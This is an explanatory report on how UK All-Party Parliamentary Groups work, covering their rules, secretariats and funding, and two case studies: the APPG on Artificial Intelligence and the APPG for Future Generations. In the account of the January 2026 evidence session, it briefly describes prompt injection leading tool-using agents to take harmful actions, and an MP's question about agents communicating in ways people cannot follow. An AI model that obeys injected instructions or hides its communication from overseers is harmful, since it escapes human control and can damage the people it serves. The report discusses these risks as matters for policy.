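# UK All-Party Parliamentary Groups as channels for AI risk advocacy

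## What an All-Party Parliamentary Group is and what its rules require

An All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) is an informal group of UK MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest in one subject. Subjects include boxing, acquired brain injury, rural services and artificial intelligence (AI). The groups have "no official status within Parliament", according to UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, and members run them for fellow members, though many groups let outside people and organisations help with administration and activities.

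That outside help explains why people worried about the risks of AI have taken an interest in APPGs. An outside organisation can act as a group's secretariat, running its meetings, papers and contacts. This lets a research centre or think tank bring its subject before legislators regularly and on parliamentary premises. The Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, is the secretariat for the APPG on Artificial Intelligence. The APPG for Future Generations grew out of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. No APPG can summon witnesses or oblige ministers to answer.

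### How an APPG differs from a select committee

A select committee is an official committee of the Commons or the Lords that examines a department, a policy or the conduct of members. One example is the Committee on Standards, which drafts the APPG rules. Under a Commons standing order, it can order any MP to attend and to produce documents relevant to an inquiry. It also has professional staff. *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), its final report on reforming the groups, lists six, including two clerks. Ministers also respond to the Committee's work. It published a first set of ideas on APPGs on 29 April 2022, and the Leader of the House of Commons sent the Government's response on 5 September.

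The Government can reply to a committee's report without agreeing with it. WiredGov's *Sub-Committee on Foreign Involvement in the Defence Supply Chain publishes Special Report* records that the Government defended its existing approach in reply to the defence sub-committee's report. But the reply put ministers' reasons in writing, so the committee could publish them and return to them later.

An APPG can request all of these things but has no power to require them. It gets no taxpayers' money, so its staff have to come from members' offices or from outside. In *Roberta Blackman-Woods asks whether All-Party Parliamentary Groups are ripe for reform*, the former MP lists the main useful things a group can still do: meet ministers, publish reports and hold evidence sessions, where it hears invited speakers. Registration also lets a group book rooms on the parliamentary estate, call its activities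 "parliamentary" and use an APPG version of the portcullis, Parliament's emblem.

Groups that use the parliamentary emblem must follow disclosure rules. Every report must state on its front cover that it is not an official publication of either House and that neither House has approved it. If an outside organisation researched or paid for the report, the cover must name that organisation. When a group or its officers write to ministers, officials or outside bodies, they must declare who funds the group. An advocacy organisation that drafts a report for an APPG therefore gains a parliamentary platform, but the rules do not allow it to hide its role.

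### Forming a group and keeping it going

The current rules come from an inquiry that the Committee on Standards opened in October 2020. The Committee published its final proposals in April 2023, and the House agreed to them on 19 July 2023 in a motion reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023). Under the motion, the new Rules were to apply from 16 October, subject to transitional arrangements. The transition ended the following spring, and PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024) gives 31 March 2024 as the date the rules took effect. Nearly 300 groups had gone by 10 April, according to Byline Times' *Nearly 300 Parliamentary Lobby Groups Disappear After New Rules on Foreign Funding* (2024). The Rules fill about three pages, and the Committee also issues a much longer Guide to the Rules with the detailed requirements.

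An APPG needs at least 20 members. Policy Connect (2025), a think tank that acts as secretariat to several APPGs, counts officers towards that total in its code of governance. Any member of either House except ministers may join. Sir Chris Bryant, who chaired the Committee on Standards, argued in the Commons that a group should have enough registered members to qualify as a proper all-party group (Christopher Chope, *Chris Requests Broader Availability of The Guide On APPG Rules*).

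Having twenty members is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because the Guide defines a member as someone who has asked to be on the group's list. *Who funds them*, a study by mySociety, a charity that publishes data about politics, found that MPs belong to around ten groups on average and that one MP was in 63. Finding people who will turn up is harder, and the rules on officers and quorum are a more direct test of that.

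A group must have four officers, including at least two MPs. At least one officer must come from a governing party and at least one from the main opposition party. The chair must be an MP, although a peer may serve as co-chair. The chair is the "registered contact", the person responsible for the group's compliance with the rules. An MP may be an officer of no more than six groups. The Committee introduced this cap because some MPs were taking on groups they had no time to oversee; the Rules set no such limit for peers. The cap makes it harder for an outside organisation to find willing MPs, since those most interested in a subject such as technology may already be officers of six groups.

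Before the reform, an APPG needed at least four officers, with no maximum. The new rules specify four "and no more", which PoliticsHome and Policy Connect both interpret as exactly four. The agenda for the Rural Services APPG's *Annual General Meeting* (2024) shows the group moving from ten office-holders, seven of them vice-chairs, to an election for four posts less than three weeks before the transition ended.

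Some entries in the Register of APPGs, Parliament's public list of the groups, nevertheless showed only three officers in 2026, most likely because a post was vacant. MySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026), a log that compares successive editions of the register, shows one group gaining a fourth officer between December 2025 and January 2026, and a similar case between the May and June editions. In the July 2023 debate, also available on Parallel Parliament, an MP predicted that a group with only four officers would have to stop and elect another if it lost one.

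A group must announce an election meeting at least a week ahead in the All-Party Notice, Parliament's bulletin of group meetings, and hold it when both Houses are sitting. The quorum is five members of either House, and one of the group's officers from the Commons must be in the room. The group then registers with the office of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, the official who investigates complaints about MPs' conduct, and reports any later change to its entry within 28 days.

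After that, a group must hold at least two formal meetings a year, one of them an annual general meeting (AGM) that elects the officers. Under the Rules, a meeting is formal if members take a decision, hold a vote or hear an outside speaker. An ordinary evidence session with a visiting AI researcher therefore needs a week's notice, five parliamentarians present and minutes. The chair is responsible for giving notice, according to a written answer of January 2025 in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2025). In practice, the secretariat is likely to draft the notice and to check shortly before the meeting that five members are coming.

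### What a secretariat does and who answers for it

The Rules set no procedure for choosing a secretariat. In evidence to the Committee on Standards (2025), the Conservative MP Neil Shastri-Hurst described how one was appointed for the APPG for Defence Technology, which he chaired and which was set up in November 2024. He already knew James Clark, who had worked for an MP and advised a former Defence Secretary, and the two agreed that a formal structure was needed. Clark's side of the arrangement came to be run through a company, APPG Secretariat Services Ltd. It organised meetings, found speakers and recruited outside "partners", who paid either £1,500 or £5,000 towards its costs. The chair and co-chair kept in touch with it, often by telephone.

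Formally, a secretariat has no authority. Under Policy Connect's code, only the parliamentary officers make executive decisions, and outsiders advise. The Rules bar a secretariat from holding the group's funds, and only an officer may have access to them. The Committee also recommended that the committee in charge of parliamentary passes state explicitly that nobody who works as an external secretariat should have one.

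Within these limits, whoever proposes the speakers, drafts the papers and keeps the contact list still has considerable influence over what a group hears, particularly when the chair is busy. Shastri-Hurst told the Committee that he had been less involved for about two months while he served on a bill committee. He also said that he had not regarded the partners' payments as the group's money, since they went to the secretariat to support its services.

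Rule 10 in the House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules* makes the chair, an MP, responsible for ensuring that "the Group and any secretariat" observe the rules, so a careless secretariat puts the chair's reputation at risk before its own.

### Money, disclosure and the £1,500 threshold

A group must register the money and help in kind it receives, with money at its actual value and help in kind in bands of £1,500, starting at £1,501 to £3,000. The January 2026 changes that mySociety logged include a benefit in kind in the £60,001 to £61,500 band and payments of £15,000 each from the drug companies Regeneron and AbbVie. If an outside organisation provides the secretariat, the group must register this and name any third party that pays for it. A consultancy that acts as secretariat must also make information about its clients available.

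A group that receives more than £1,500 in outside benefits in a calendar year has further duties. The Committee chose this two-tier system after small groups objected to applying heavy rules to all, and it judged that groups without outside support posed little risk.

| | Every group | Group with outside benefits over £1,500 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum at the AGM | Five members of either House | Eight, not counting the person who chairs the meeting |
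| Chair of the AGM | No special rule | An MP from outside the group, whom the Speaker nominates |
| Accounts | Yearly statement of income and expenditure, even if nil | The same |
| Annual report | None | Yearly report on the group's work |
| Foreign-government money | Officers must check the source of benefits | Officers must check, and the group publishes a statement |
| Who answers for compliance | The chair | The chair, and all four officers jointly and severally for the extra duties |

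"Jointly and severally" means that each of the four officers is answerable for all the extra duties. A free secretariat counts as a benefit in kind, and £1,500 buys very little professional time, so almost any group with a working outside secretariat will fall in the right-hand column. An organisation that offers to act as secretariat is therefore asking the chair and three other parliamentarians to accept personal liability.

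A separate rule bars groups from accepting a secretariat that a foreign government provides or funds, and officers must carry out due diligence to check whether such a government is the eventual source of the money. Groups may accept other benefits from a foreign government if they register them. The Guide still contained the same wording in May 2026, when an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2026) quoted it in response to a broader question about whether lobbyists who run APPGs could take money from overseas sources. As worded, the ban covers only governments, so a foreign charity or company may pay for a secretariat if the group discloses this and no foreign government is the eventual source of the money.

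### How enforcement works

Even a small lapse can lead to an inquiry by the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards. The Commissioner investigated the APPG for Boxing after a complainant alleged that it had failed to supply, within 28 days, information about the clients of the consultancy that acted as its secretariat. The Commissioner's *Rectification* records that the inquiry opened on 1 February 2022, that it revealed some confusion, and that the Commissioner and the MP Chris Evans were still exchanging letters in late May. Rectification is the procedure for less serious breaches, in which the MP accepts and corrects the fault and the Commissioner closes the case without referring it to the Committee on Standards. The 2023 reform then set a 28-day limit for all information that a group must give on request.

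A funding partner of the secretariat of Shastri-Hurst's group, RUK Advanced Systems Ltd, turned out to be controlled by the Israeli government. The secretariat had checked partners on Companies House, the public register of companies, but Shastri-Hurst admitted it had not occurred to him that one sub-tab of an entry needed checking. He had also missed an advice note sent to him in December 2024. He reported himself and resigned as chair, and the group later closed.

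The Commissioner held that officers could not delegate due diligence and counted 42 breaches. The Committee on Standards' *4th Report* (2025) disagreed on both points. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of the ruling, *4th Report* (2025), the Committee found a single breach and held that a chair may delegate the checks to a secretariat but remains responsible for the result. The Committee recommended a written apology, criticised the rules as ambiguous and promised to review their clarity in 2026. It is sensible for a secretariat to follow the strict reading by doing the checks, then having an officer repeat them and keeping a record.

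One case began with a complaint and the other with the chair himself coming forward. Routine supervision is weaker. Groups must publish their membership lists, or supply them on request if they have no website, according to an official answer in Streetguide's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2024). When mySociety emailed 236 groups for their lists, 94 did not respond and two declined. The Commissioner's office does not hold the groups' income and expenditure statements, according to another answer of May 2026 on Parallel Parliament, so anyone who wants to see them has to check a group's website or ask the group.

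## Working through an existing group: the APPG on Artificial Intelligence

An organisation can brief Parliament on AI through an existing group, without the duties of founding and running its own. The APPG on Artificial Intelligence has existed since 2017, and outside organisations can speak at its meetings, join its advisory board or pay for closer access. In June 2026 the board included two organisations known for their work on extreme risks from AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute. The other eighteen members included Meta, BT and Deloitte, and most of the group's programme covers subjects other than extreme risks.

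### Purpose, officers and secretariat

The group began in January 2017, after an extraordinary general meeting in 2016, according to Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* lists its registered purpose as addressing the "economic, social and ethical implications" of developing and using AI. The group's 2026–27 brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, puts more emphasis on promoting the technology. The aim it gives is for every part of the economy to benefit from AI as fully as possible, provided that people use it responsibly.

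The co-chairs in June 2026 were the Labour MP Allison Gardner and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The vice-chairs were Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, and Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer. Two more peers were honorary vice-chairs. The group used to have far more officers, but fifteen left their posts on 13 December 2023, most likely because of the new limit of four. Six of the fifteen were still on the membership list in 2026. That list has 30 MPs and 13 peers besides the officers and honorary vice-chairs.

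The Big Innovation Centre has been the group's secretariat throughout, and its chief executive, Birgitte Andersen, is the group's main contact. The Centre's duties include the programme, the publications, "advocacy and outreach" and relations with partners. APPG AI (2023) also called it the group's "research hub". The same organisation therefore recruits the supporters, arranges the meetings and publishes the results.

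### How official the group is

The Big Innovation Centre calls the group "the only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on AI. The brochure uses nearly the same wording, as does the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board*, which announced that one of the university's professors had joined the board.

The claim does not fit the informal status of APPGs, which the brochure mentions just beforehand. APPGs are not permanent either. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation and Responsibility APPG* shows that another technology group, of which Lord Clement-Jones was once vice-chair, was last on the Register in December 2025 and had gone by 13 April 2026. The word "only" is also doubtful, since select committees can inquire into AI too and there is another APPG in a related field. Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging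 Technologies APPG* records that the April edition of the Register was the first to include that group, which is chaired by the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner.

The brochure's last page also wrongly states that Parliament appointed the Big Innovation Centre as secretariat. Parliament registers groups but does not choose their secretariats. An organisation that joins the board would be safer describing the APPG as an informal cross-party group, since any MP who knows the Rules will recognise that a grander description is inaccurate.

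### The yearly cycle and the published brief

The group promises at least six evidence sessions and four advisory board meetings a year, plus occasional policy briefings. APPG AI (2024) advertised much the same cycle in October 2024, soon after the general election. The June 2026 brochure lists seven regular sessions for 2026 and seven for 2027. Every board meeting falls on the day of an evidence session, so board members can attend both in one trip. The brochure sets out the questions for each session, some more than a year ahead, which gives prospective speakers time to prepare.

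Speakers give short statements and then take questions from MPs and peers. The session of 26 January 2026 ran for two hours in a House of Lords committee room, and Andersen, the rapporteur, was responsible for the write-up. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), the resulting 50-page document, came out in February and contains findings, advice for five kinds of reader, the speakers' statements and a summary of each speaker's position. The group calls it a "Parliamentary Brief", but the Big Innovation Centre published it. The secretariat posts briefs on Pavilion, its app and website, and shares them with policymakers.

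The printed statements look like lightly corrected machine transcription. Meta appears once as "Beta", and "agentic" AI (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) appears several times as "authentic" AI. A speaker with a precise technical point would benefit from giving the secretariat a written text.

### Ways in and what they cost

| Way in | What it gives | Documented cost |
|---|---|---|
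| Speaker | A short statement, questions from members and a place in the published brief | No fee documented |
| Advisory board member | Four meetings a year, a say in the group's strategy and a public listing | No published price |
| Associate | Full access to the group's resources, early invitations and a directory entry | No published price |
| Financial supporter | Public thanks on the group's material | About £4,800 each on average in 2024–25, as a rough estimate |
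| Reception partner | A networking event for around 200 people, typically on Parliament's terrace | No published price |
| Adviser to one member | A chance to inform that member's questions | Staff time |

An advocate can start with a free Pavilion account. A membership leaflet from APPG AI (2023) listed publications, videos and online evidence meetings at the free level, with a "standard membership" above it. The reports and events calendar are public, so an associate is mainly paying for earlier invitations and contacts.

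How the group picks its speakers is not documented, but links to the board may help. Two of the five people who gave evidence in January 2026 came from organisations with such links: IFS, a software company with a board seat, and Osborne Clarke, a law firm that had paid towards the secretariat for years. The University of Sheffield expected its professor and four colleagues to give evidence as part of the role. A board seat is not required, however, since the other January speakers included academics from Strathclyde and Cambridge, which are not on the group's lists of board members or payers.

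Other bodies can also hold events jointly with the group. The 2026 programme included a meeting on AI and fusion energy with the APPG on fusion energy, and a breakfast briefing with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four UK regulators. Neither was one of the seven regular sessions, so a partner can bring the group a subject outside its main calendar.

An organisation can advise a single member without the secretariat's agreement. It can read the published questions, find a member who cares about the subject and offer a page of background before the session. This would have been worthwhile in January 2026, because members asked about the danger from very advanced AI, which the speakers had not raised in their prepared statements.

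### Who has paid

Parallel Parliament's history of the Register and mySociety's log of changes to it show who has paid the Big Innovation Centre to run the group.

| Period | Payers named |
|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| July 2017 to July 2020 | None; the entries give only the Big Innovation Centre |
| January 2020 to January 2021 | Thirteen, including Microsoft, Oracle, Blue Prism, Deloitte and PwC |
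| January 2021 to January 2023 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | Nineteen, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, BT, Capgemini, Deloitte and Santander |
| January to October 2026 | None; the entry gives only the Big Innovation Centre |

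Some of the periods overlap because the group made new entries before the old ones ran out. Professional firms have paid most consistently, and Deloitte appears in every list with named funders. Microsoft and Oracle appear only in 2020.

The first entry after the 2024 election valued the secretariat at between £90,001 and £91,500 for the year. Split equally among the nineteen payers, that would be about £4,800 each, close to the £5,000 that some partners paid to support the defence technology group described earlier. This figure is only a rough guide to the price, because the entry does not break the sum down and the value of a secretariat may differ from what its funders pay. One of the nineteen was Innovate UK, a government agency, so some public money did reach the secretariat indirectly.

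That entry had gone by February 2026, when mySociety recorded that the Register showed no benefits for the group. A new entry, registered on 30 March, covers 26 January to 20 October 2026 and lists the secretariat's value as £49,501 to £51,000. Over a full year that would be about £68,000, a quarter less than before. The description in mySociety's log is just "Secretariat", and the entry had not changed by 29 June.

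APPGs must name third-party payers, so either nobody outside the Big Innovation Centre was paying in 2026 or the AI group's entry was incomplete. Incomplete entries can be corrected. The Data Centres APPG, for example, at first registered only a "Secretariat", then updated its entry in May 2026 to name Google and ARK Data Centres as the payers, according to mySociety's June log. Anyone who wants to know who pays for the AI group now can ask its chair or secretariat.

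Organisations that pay tend to have a seat on the advisory board, but a seat does not prove payment. The Big Innovation Centre's page has an undated list of 24 board members, which includes at least 17 of the 19 payers for 2024–25. At least six organisations on that list, including Meta and the University of Surrey, were not among the payers. On the June 2026 board, seven of the twenty organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, had never appeared in a declared list of payers.

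### Where AI risk enters the programme

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that studies how to manage advanced AI, is a past payer and a board member, represented by its head of policy, Markus Anderljung. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, joined more recently and is represented by its UK policy lead, Oliver Ritchie. The brochure lists both under "Governance & Standards", next to the British Standards Institution. Neither the brochure nor the January brief records what they have proposed, so it is hard to judge how much difference their seats have made.

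None of the fourteen regular sessions planned for 2026 and 2027 has severe or catastrophic risk as its main subject, if that means harm on the scale of mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI. Two sessions cover it in part:

- The January 2026 session on future technologies had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, as one of six themes. One of its questions was how to "evaluate, align, and safely deploy" such systems.
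- The September 2027 session on national security is due to cover autonomous weapons, attacks that combine hacking with misinformation, and the resilience of critical infrastructure.

A more generous count could add the September 2026 session on Britain's place in the world, which included a question about safeguards for defence AI. The May 2027 session on "choice, consent and control" is less relevant than it sounds, because it is about software that steers people's everyday decisions. "AI Safety, Standards & Ethical Governance" is on the group's list of key topics, but no session in the two-year calendar has that title. The other sessions cover subjects such as AI Growth Zones, driverless cars, welfare, manufacturing and education.

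The two risk organisations could most obviously use a board seat to ask for the missing session. The quarterly meetings are for reviewing the group's direction, and the joint events show that the calendar can change.

### The session of 26 January 2026

The best-known speaker was Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who spoke online. He had left as Meta's chief AI scientist about a month earlier to build a new company, AMI Labs. The others were Viv Kendon, a quantum physicist at Strathclyde; Mihaela van der Schaar, who works on machine learning and medicine at Cambridge; Bob De Caux, chief AI officer of IFS; and Mark Taylor, a partner at Osborne Clarke. None of them came from an organisation that specialises in catastrophic risk.

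LeCun told the group that future AI would be very different from today's language models, and that it was dangerous to extrapolate from current systems. He stressed the danger of concentrated power, arguing that if AI assistants come to filter most of what people read and hear, a few American or Chinese companies should not control them. He proposed open models that anyone can adapt, supported jointly by governments outside the US and China. He wanted governments to regulate uses of AI that affect people's lives but leave research and development alone, because heavy rules would favour the largest firms.

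De Caux's evidence was the most useful for anyone worried about AI systems acting on their own. He described agents that already create work orders and schedule crews in industry, and he wanted firm limits on them, such as human approvals, audit trails and a fallback mode in which they only recommend actions. He also warned of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. An agent with access to tools may follow them and take a harmful action instead of just giving a bad answer. He recommended a named operator for every high-impact agent and a duty to report incidents. Van der Schaar wanted the NHS to become a testbed for agents, with continuous monitoring in place of one-off approval. Kendon covered quantum computing and Taylor covered artificially generated training data.

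Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, came up in the questions. The law firm CMS, which has a board seat, published its own account, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four days later. An MP asked how parliamentarians could protect the human race and avoid being "hoodwinked", and whether agents might invent ways of communicating that people could not follow. Kendon replied that the problem was not new and that standards might deal with it. Van der Schaar thought agents from different companies might be safer. A peer pointed out that the Lords had debated superintelligence twice in three weeks.

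LeCun answered that worrying about superintelligence now was like worrying about turbojets in 1915. His reason was that people mistake fluent systems for intelligent ones, because language is simple compared with the physical world. But the first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939, and 24 years is not long for governments to agree on rules for a dangerous technology. The comparison also assumes that superintelligence is far away, which is the point in dispute. The panel had nobody to argue that current methods will lead to general AI within a few years.

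Members also asked whether the UK needs an AI bill. LeCun would support one that sped up infrastructure but thought regulating the technology itself would do harm. De Caux preferred rules for each sector. Kendon thought it was too early for a bill. Van der Schaar wanted regulators to understand the technology fully and not to copy the US or the EU.

The brief sets out five priorities for the UK: lead in deploying agentic AI, treat data as national infrastructure, build domestic computing capacity, lead in governing autonomous systems, and invest in skills and regulators. The fourth includes proposals that safety advocates could support, such as continuous oversight, clear accountability and standards for systems in which many agents interact. But the brief also advises policymakers not to regulate research and "core technologies". Many people worried about catastrophic risk want controls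 on how companies train their most capable models, which this advice would rule out. The first priority also fits poorly with one of LeCun's answers. According to CMS, he expected future systems to be something other than agentic models, because those are too difficult to control.

On general AI, the brief reports that "most speakers" considered AGI and superintelligence to be longer-term concerns, and that there was caution about letting speculative risks distract from present needs. There is little published evidence for "most". CMS attributes the view only to LeCun, and it does not appear in the printed statements from the other four speakers, though they may have agreed with him in the room. The brief also leaves out the MP's question about protecting the human race and the discussion of an AI bill, so a member who relied on it would not know that colleagues had raised either.

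## Founding a group and running its secretariat: the APPG for Future Generations

An organisation that wants more control than a seat on another group's advisory board gives can help MPs found a new group and then run it for them. People concerned about extreme risks did this with the APPG for Future Generations. Cambridge students started it in 2017, and a small paid secretariat took over in 2019. The group dropped off the Register in March 2024 and returned in November 2025. Its staff published their spending and what they thought they had achieved, and four years later one of them reviewed how much had lasted.

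### From a student paper to a parliamentary group

Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, three members of a student society called the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, came up with the idea. They studied how other political systems represent future generations, using cases from Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales. An APPG was the first of their paper's seven recommendations, according to FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development.

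The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had supported the society's creation in 2016, backed the plan. CSER's stated reasons for choosing an APPG were that it would have direct access to political decision-making and stay independent of the government. An APPG is also much easier to set up than a commissioner or a select committee, since it needs no new law or vote of either House.

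The inaugural meeting elected Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, as chair and Bambos Charalambous, also Labour, as vice-chair. The other officers were the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan and Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had co-founded CSER. Having a founder in the House of Lords, as few outside organisations do, probably made the first steps easier for CSER. Seventeen other MPs and peers had joined Zeichner by the public launch on 22 January 2018, according to CSER, which hosted the student-run secretariat.

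### Why "future generations" and not AI

CSER expected the group to challenge short-termism in politics and to improve discussion of "future generations, and hence existential risk". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Because extinction would leave no future generations, an MP who accepts a duty to them already has a reason to care about it, even before being convinced that AI or an engineered virus might cause it. There was probably also a practical reason for focusing on future generations, since the APPG on Artificial Intelligence had been running since January 2017 and a second AI group would have had to compete with it for members.

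At the first meeting, Simon Beard, a CSER researcher, told members that technologies such as AI are hard to regulate because nobody may know their true potential for many years, although people are in a strong position to influence their development now. The public case for the group went well beyond AI. In PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term*, Charalambous, by then the chair, put technology alongside the climate, crime, poverty and social care. He blamed short-term thinking on the 24-hour news cycle and the few years ministers have before the next election or reshuffle.

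The group's broad subject attracted members from across Parliament. In *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (2021), Natasha Brian and Sam Hilton, who both worked for the secretariat, counted 108 members in June 2021, including 38 from Labour, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbench peers. The subject also attracted allies who would have had little reason to join a group on AI, such as Lord Bird of *The Big Issue*, the magazine sold by homeless people. He became co-chair and led a campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill.

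The Scottish National Party (SNP) took up the group's proposal for a bill on future generations but changed the title to refer to "sustainable development", the term other charities preferred. Brian and Hilton worried that someone else might use the phrase "future generations" to promote policies the group did not support. AI received little attention, and none of the projects they list for 2020–21 was mainly about it.

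### What the secretariat did

Students and volunteers ran the group for about 18 months. In late 2018 they chose two successors, Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who had starting funds of about £30,000. Hilton had worked in the civil service and in charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. Baylon had worked in defence and think tanks. Hilton did most of the work from March 2019, and Brian joined as a full-time junior colleague in spring 2020. Hilton later published this history under the forum name weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*.

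Brian and Hilton roughly estimate that events and recruitment, the most visible part of a secretariat's job, took only a fifth of staff time in 2020–21. Campaigns took 35%, research 25%, and administration and networking the rest. The group held 13 events in 13 months, all online because of the pandemic. Median attendance in 2021 was 13 parliamentarians, above the quorum of five that formal meetings now need.

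Much of the campaign work involved helping individual members. The staff helped Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, apply successfully for a Commons debate on global human security. They then drafted her speaking notes and an article, briefed other members and contacted the minister's office. They helped Philippa Whitford, an SNP MP, draft a party conference resolution and introduced her to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, whose role Whitford wanted to replicate in Scotland. They introduced Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, to the manager of Lord Bird's campaign, and Fell later took forward a Commons version of the bill.

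The research was more uneven. Hilton and Baylon wrote a paper on how the government identifies and prepares for disasters, using interviews, mostly from before the pandemic, with twelve current and former civil servants. A larger inquiry into long-term thinking in policy had a steering committee of five MPs and three peers. Its witnesses included the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre and former heads of the civil service. The staff planned to publish the inquiry's report in early 2021, but it was still unpublished in December 2025. Hilton thought then that the near-final draft was good but out of date.

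The secretariat later moved to the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank on catastrophic risk and long-term policy. Hilton and Baylon were its co-directors, so the same people stayed in charge, and they continued to work closely with CSER. They wrote in the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat* that they set the agenda with the parliamentary members, then looked for funders who supported it. In Policy Connect's health group, by contrast, the officers set the agenda and Policy Connect has editorial control of the publications.

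Who held the job visibly affected the programme. Under Hilton, events and papers followed members' interests but also matched his own interests in government decision-making, national risk and pandemics. Brian resigned in March 2022, and Baylon went full-time late that year. The group then turned towards defence, scenario planning and Ukraine. Its main publication of 2023 was a set of scenarios for Ukraine's reconstruction, written with a cross-party group in the Ukrainian parliament and supported by the UN Development Programme. Hilton later thought that effective altruism donors might for a while have been paying for work that did not closely match their interests, and that he should have warned them more clearly.

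### The results for 2020–21

The impact report covers the 13 months from 1 June 2020 to 30 June 2021, when the secretariat spent £63,500 and had about 1.7 full-time-equivalent staff. It had hoped to meet 80% of its targets and judged that it had met 59%. It had wanted 10% of all MPs and peers as members and reached 7.5%. The inquiry's delay made it miss several other targets, including press coverage of the inquiry's findings, a meeting with the Cabinet Office about them and the adoption of one of the inquiry's ideas.

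Brian and Hilton claimed two policy changes as successes. One was a government commitment to "review our approach to risk assessment", which they cited from page 89 of the Integrated Review, the March 2021 statement of security and foreign policy. The other was the Scottish Government's plan for a Future Generations Commissioner. The previous year's report had claimed a third, a House of Lords select committee on risk assessment and risk planning.

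For each change, the staff gave a rating and two percentages. "Attribution" is the group's share of the work outsiders did to bring the change about. "Counterfactual" is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. Hilton revised the figures in 2025.

| Change | Judgement in 2021 | Judgement in 2025 | Position in December 2025, according to Hilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of government risk assessment | High impact; attribution 85%; counterfactual 67% | Medium impact; attribution 50%; counterfactual 67% (judged together with the Lords committee) | Noticeably better risk assessment, little change in accountability, none in spending rules |
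| Scottish Future Generations Commissioner | Medium impact; attribution 95%; counterfactual 95% | Low impact; attribution 45%; counterfactual 95% | No commissioner, and a law to create one somewhat unlikely |

Readers can confirm from official documents that the government made its commitment and that the Lords committee existed, but the percentages are the staff's opinion. On risk assessment, the staff had good evidence of official interest, including a letter from the Deputy National Security Adviser thanking Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review.

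The order of events makes it less clear how much the APPG mattered. Cabinet Office staff privately promised a review by email in November 2020, three months before the group launched the paper in Parliament. The launch cannot have prompted that promise, though it may have helped to make it public. Brian and Hilton admitted that their easy success might mean the government was already planning something similar. Hilton and Baylon had also written the paper as CSER research affiliates, with extra money from a donor. The APPG added forewords by a Conservative and a Labour MP and an audience of more than 32 parliamentarians, but a think tank with no APPG could have sent the same paper to the same officials.

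The group's role is easier to trace in Scotland, because Whitford's resolution passed at the SNP conference in November 2020 and most of its content went into the party's next manifesto. But a public consultation in 2023 produced mixed views on a commissioner, and Hilton did not expect a backbencher's bill to pass in the Scottish Parliament before the 2026 election. The counterfactual figure of 95% may be right, but the government has not carried out the plan it refers to.

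Staff spent a quarter of their time on Lord Bird's bill, more than on any other project. It came first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills, and only three peers spoke against it in debate. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties had short meetings with young supporters of the bill. But the government had already said in March 2020 that it could not support the bill as it stood, and the Attorney General's office later wrote that existing arrangements were sufficient. Brian and Hilton concluded that the group should focus less on the bill and seek smaller changes in the same direction.

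None of the claimed changes was specifically about AI. The review of risk assessment came closest, because it could have led the government to plan for AI disasters. Hilton found that the public National Risk Register had improved, with more detail and some risks considered over five years instead of two. He thought it still left out very unlikely but very severe risks, such as those from AI. The government discusses AI in other documents and funds AI safety research, but Hilton did not credit the group with either. He concluded that more specific work on particular risks might have achieved more.

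### Recommendations to donors

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended the group. It cited a "concrete preliminary impact" on policy and a clear plan for growth, and argued that extra effort would be valuable because so few people in politics work on future generations. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* mentions AI only as work the group would like to do with more money, on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), autonomous weapons and the cybersecurity of AI systems.

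Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, also recommended the group for a time. It based this on the Founders Pledge evaluation, so the two endorsements were not independent. It later limited its recommendations to those of evaluators it had investigated itself, so it stopped recommending the group, though people could still donate to the group through the website.

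The achievements on both pages are largely those in the secretariat's own reports. Founders Pledge wrote that the group had supported Lord Rees in calling for the Lords committee on risk. Giving What We Can overstated the group's role by writing that the APPG "created" the committee, since APPGs cannot create Lords committees.

### What a secretariat costs

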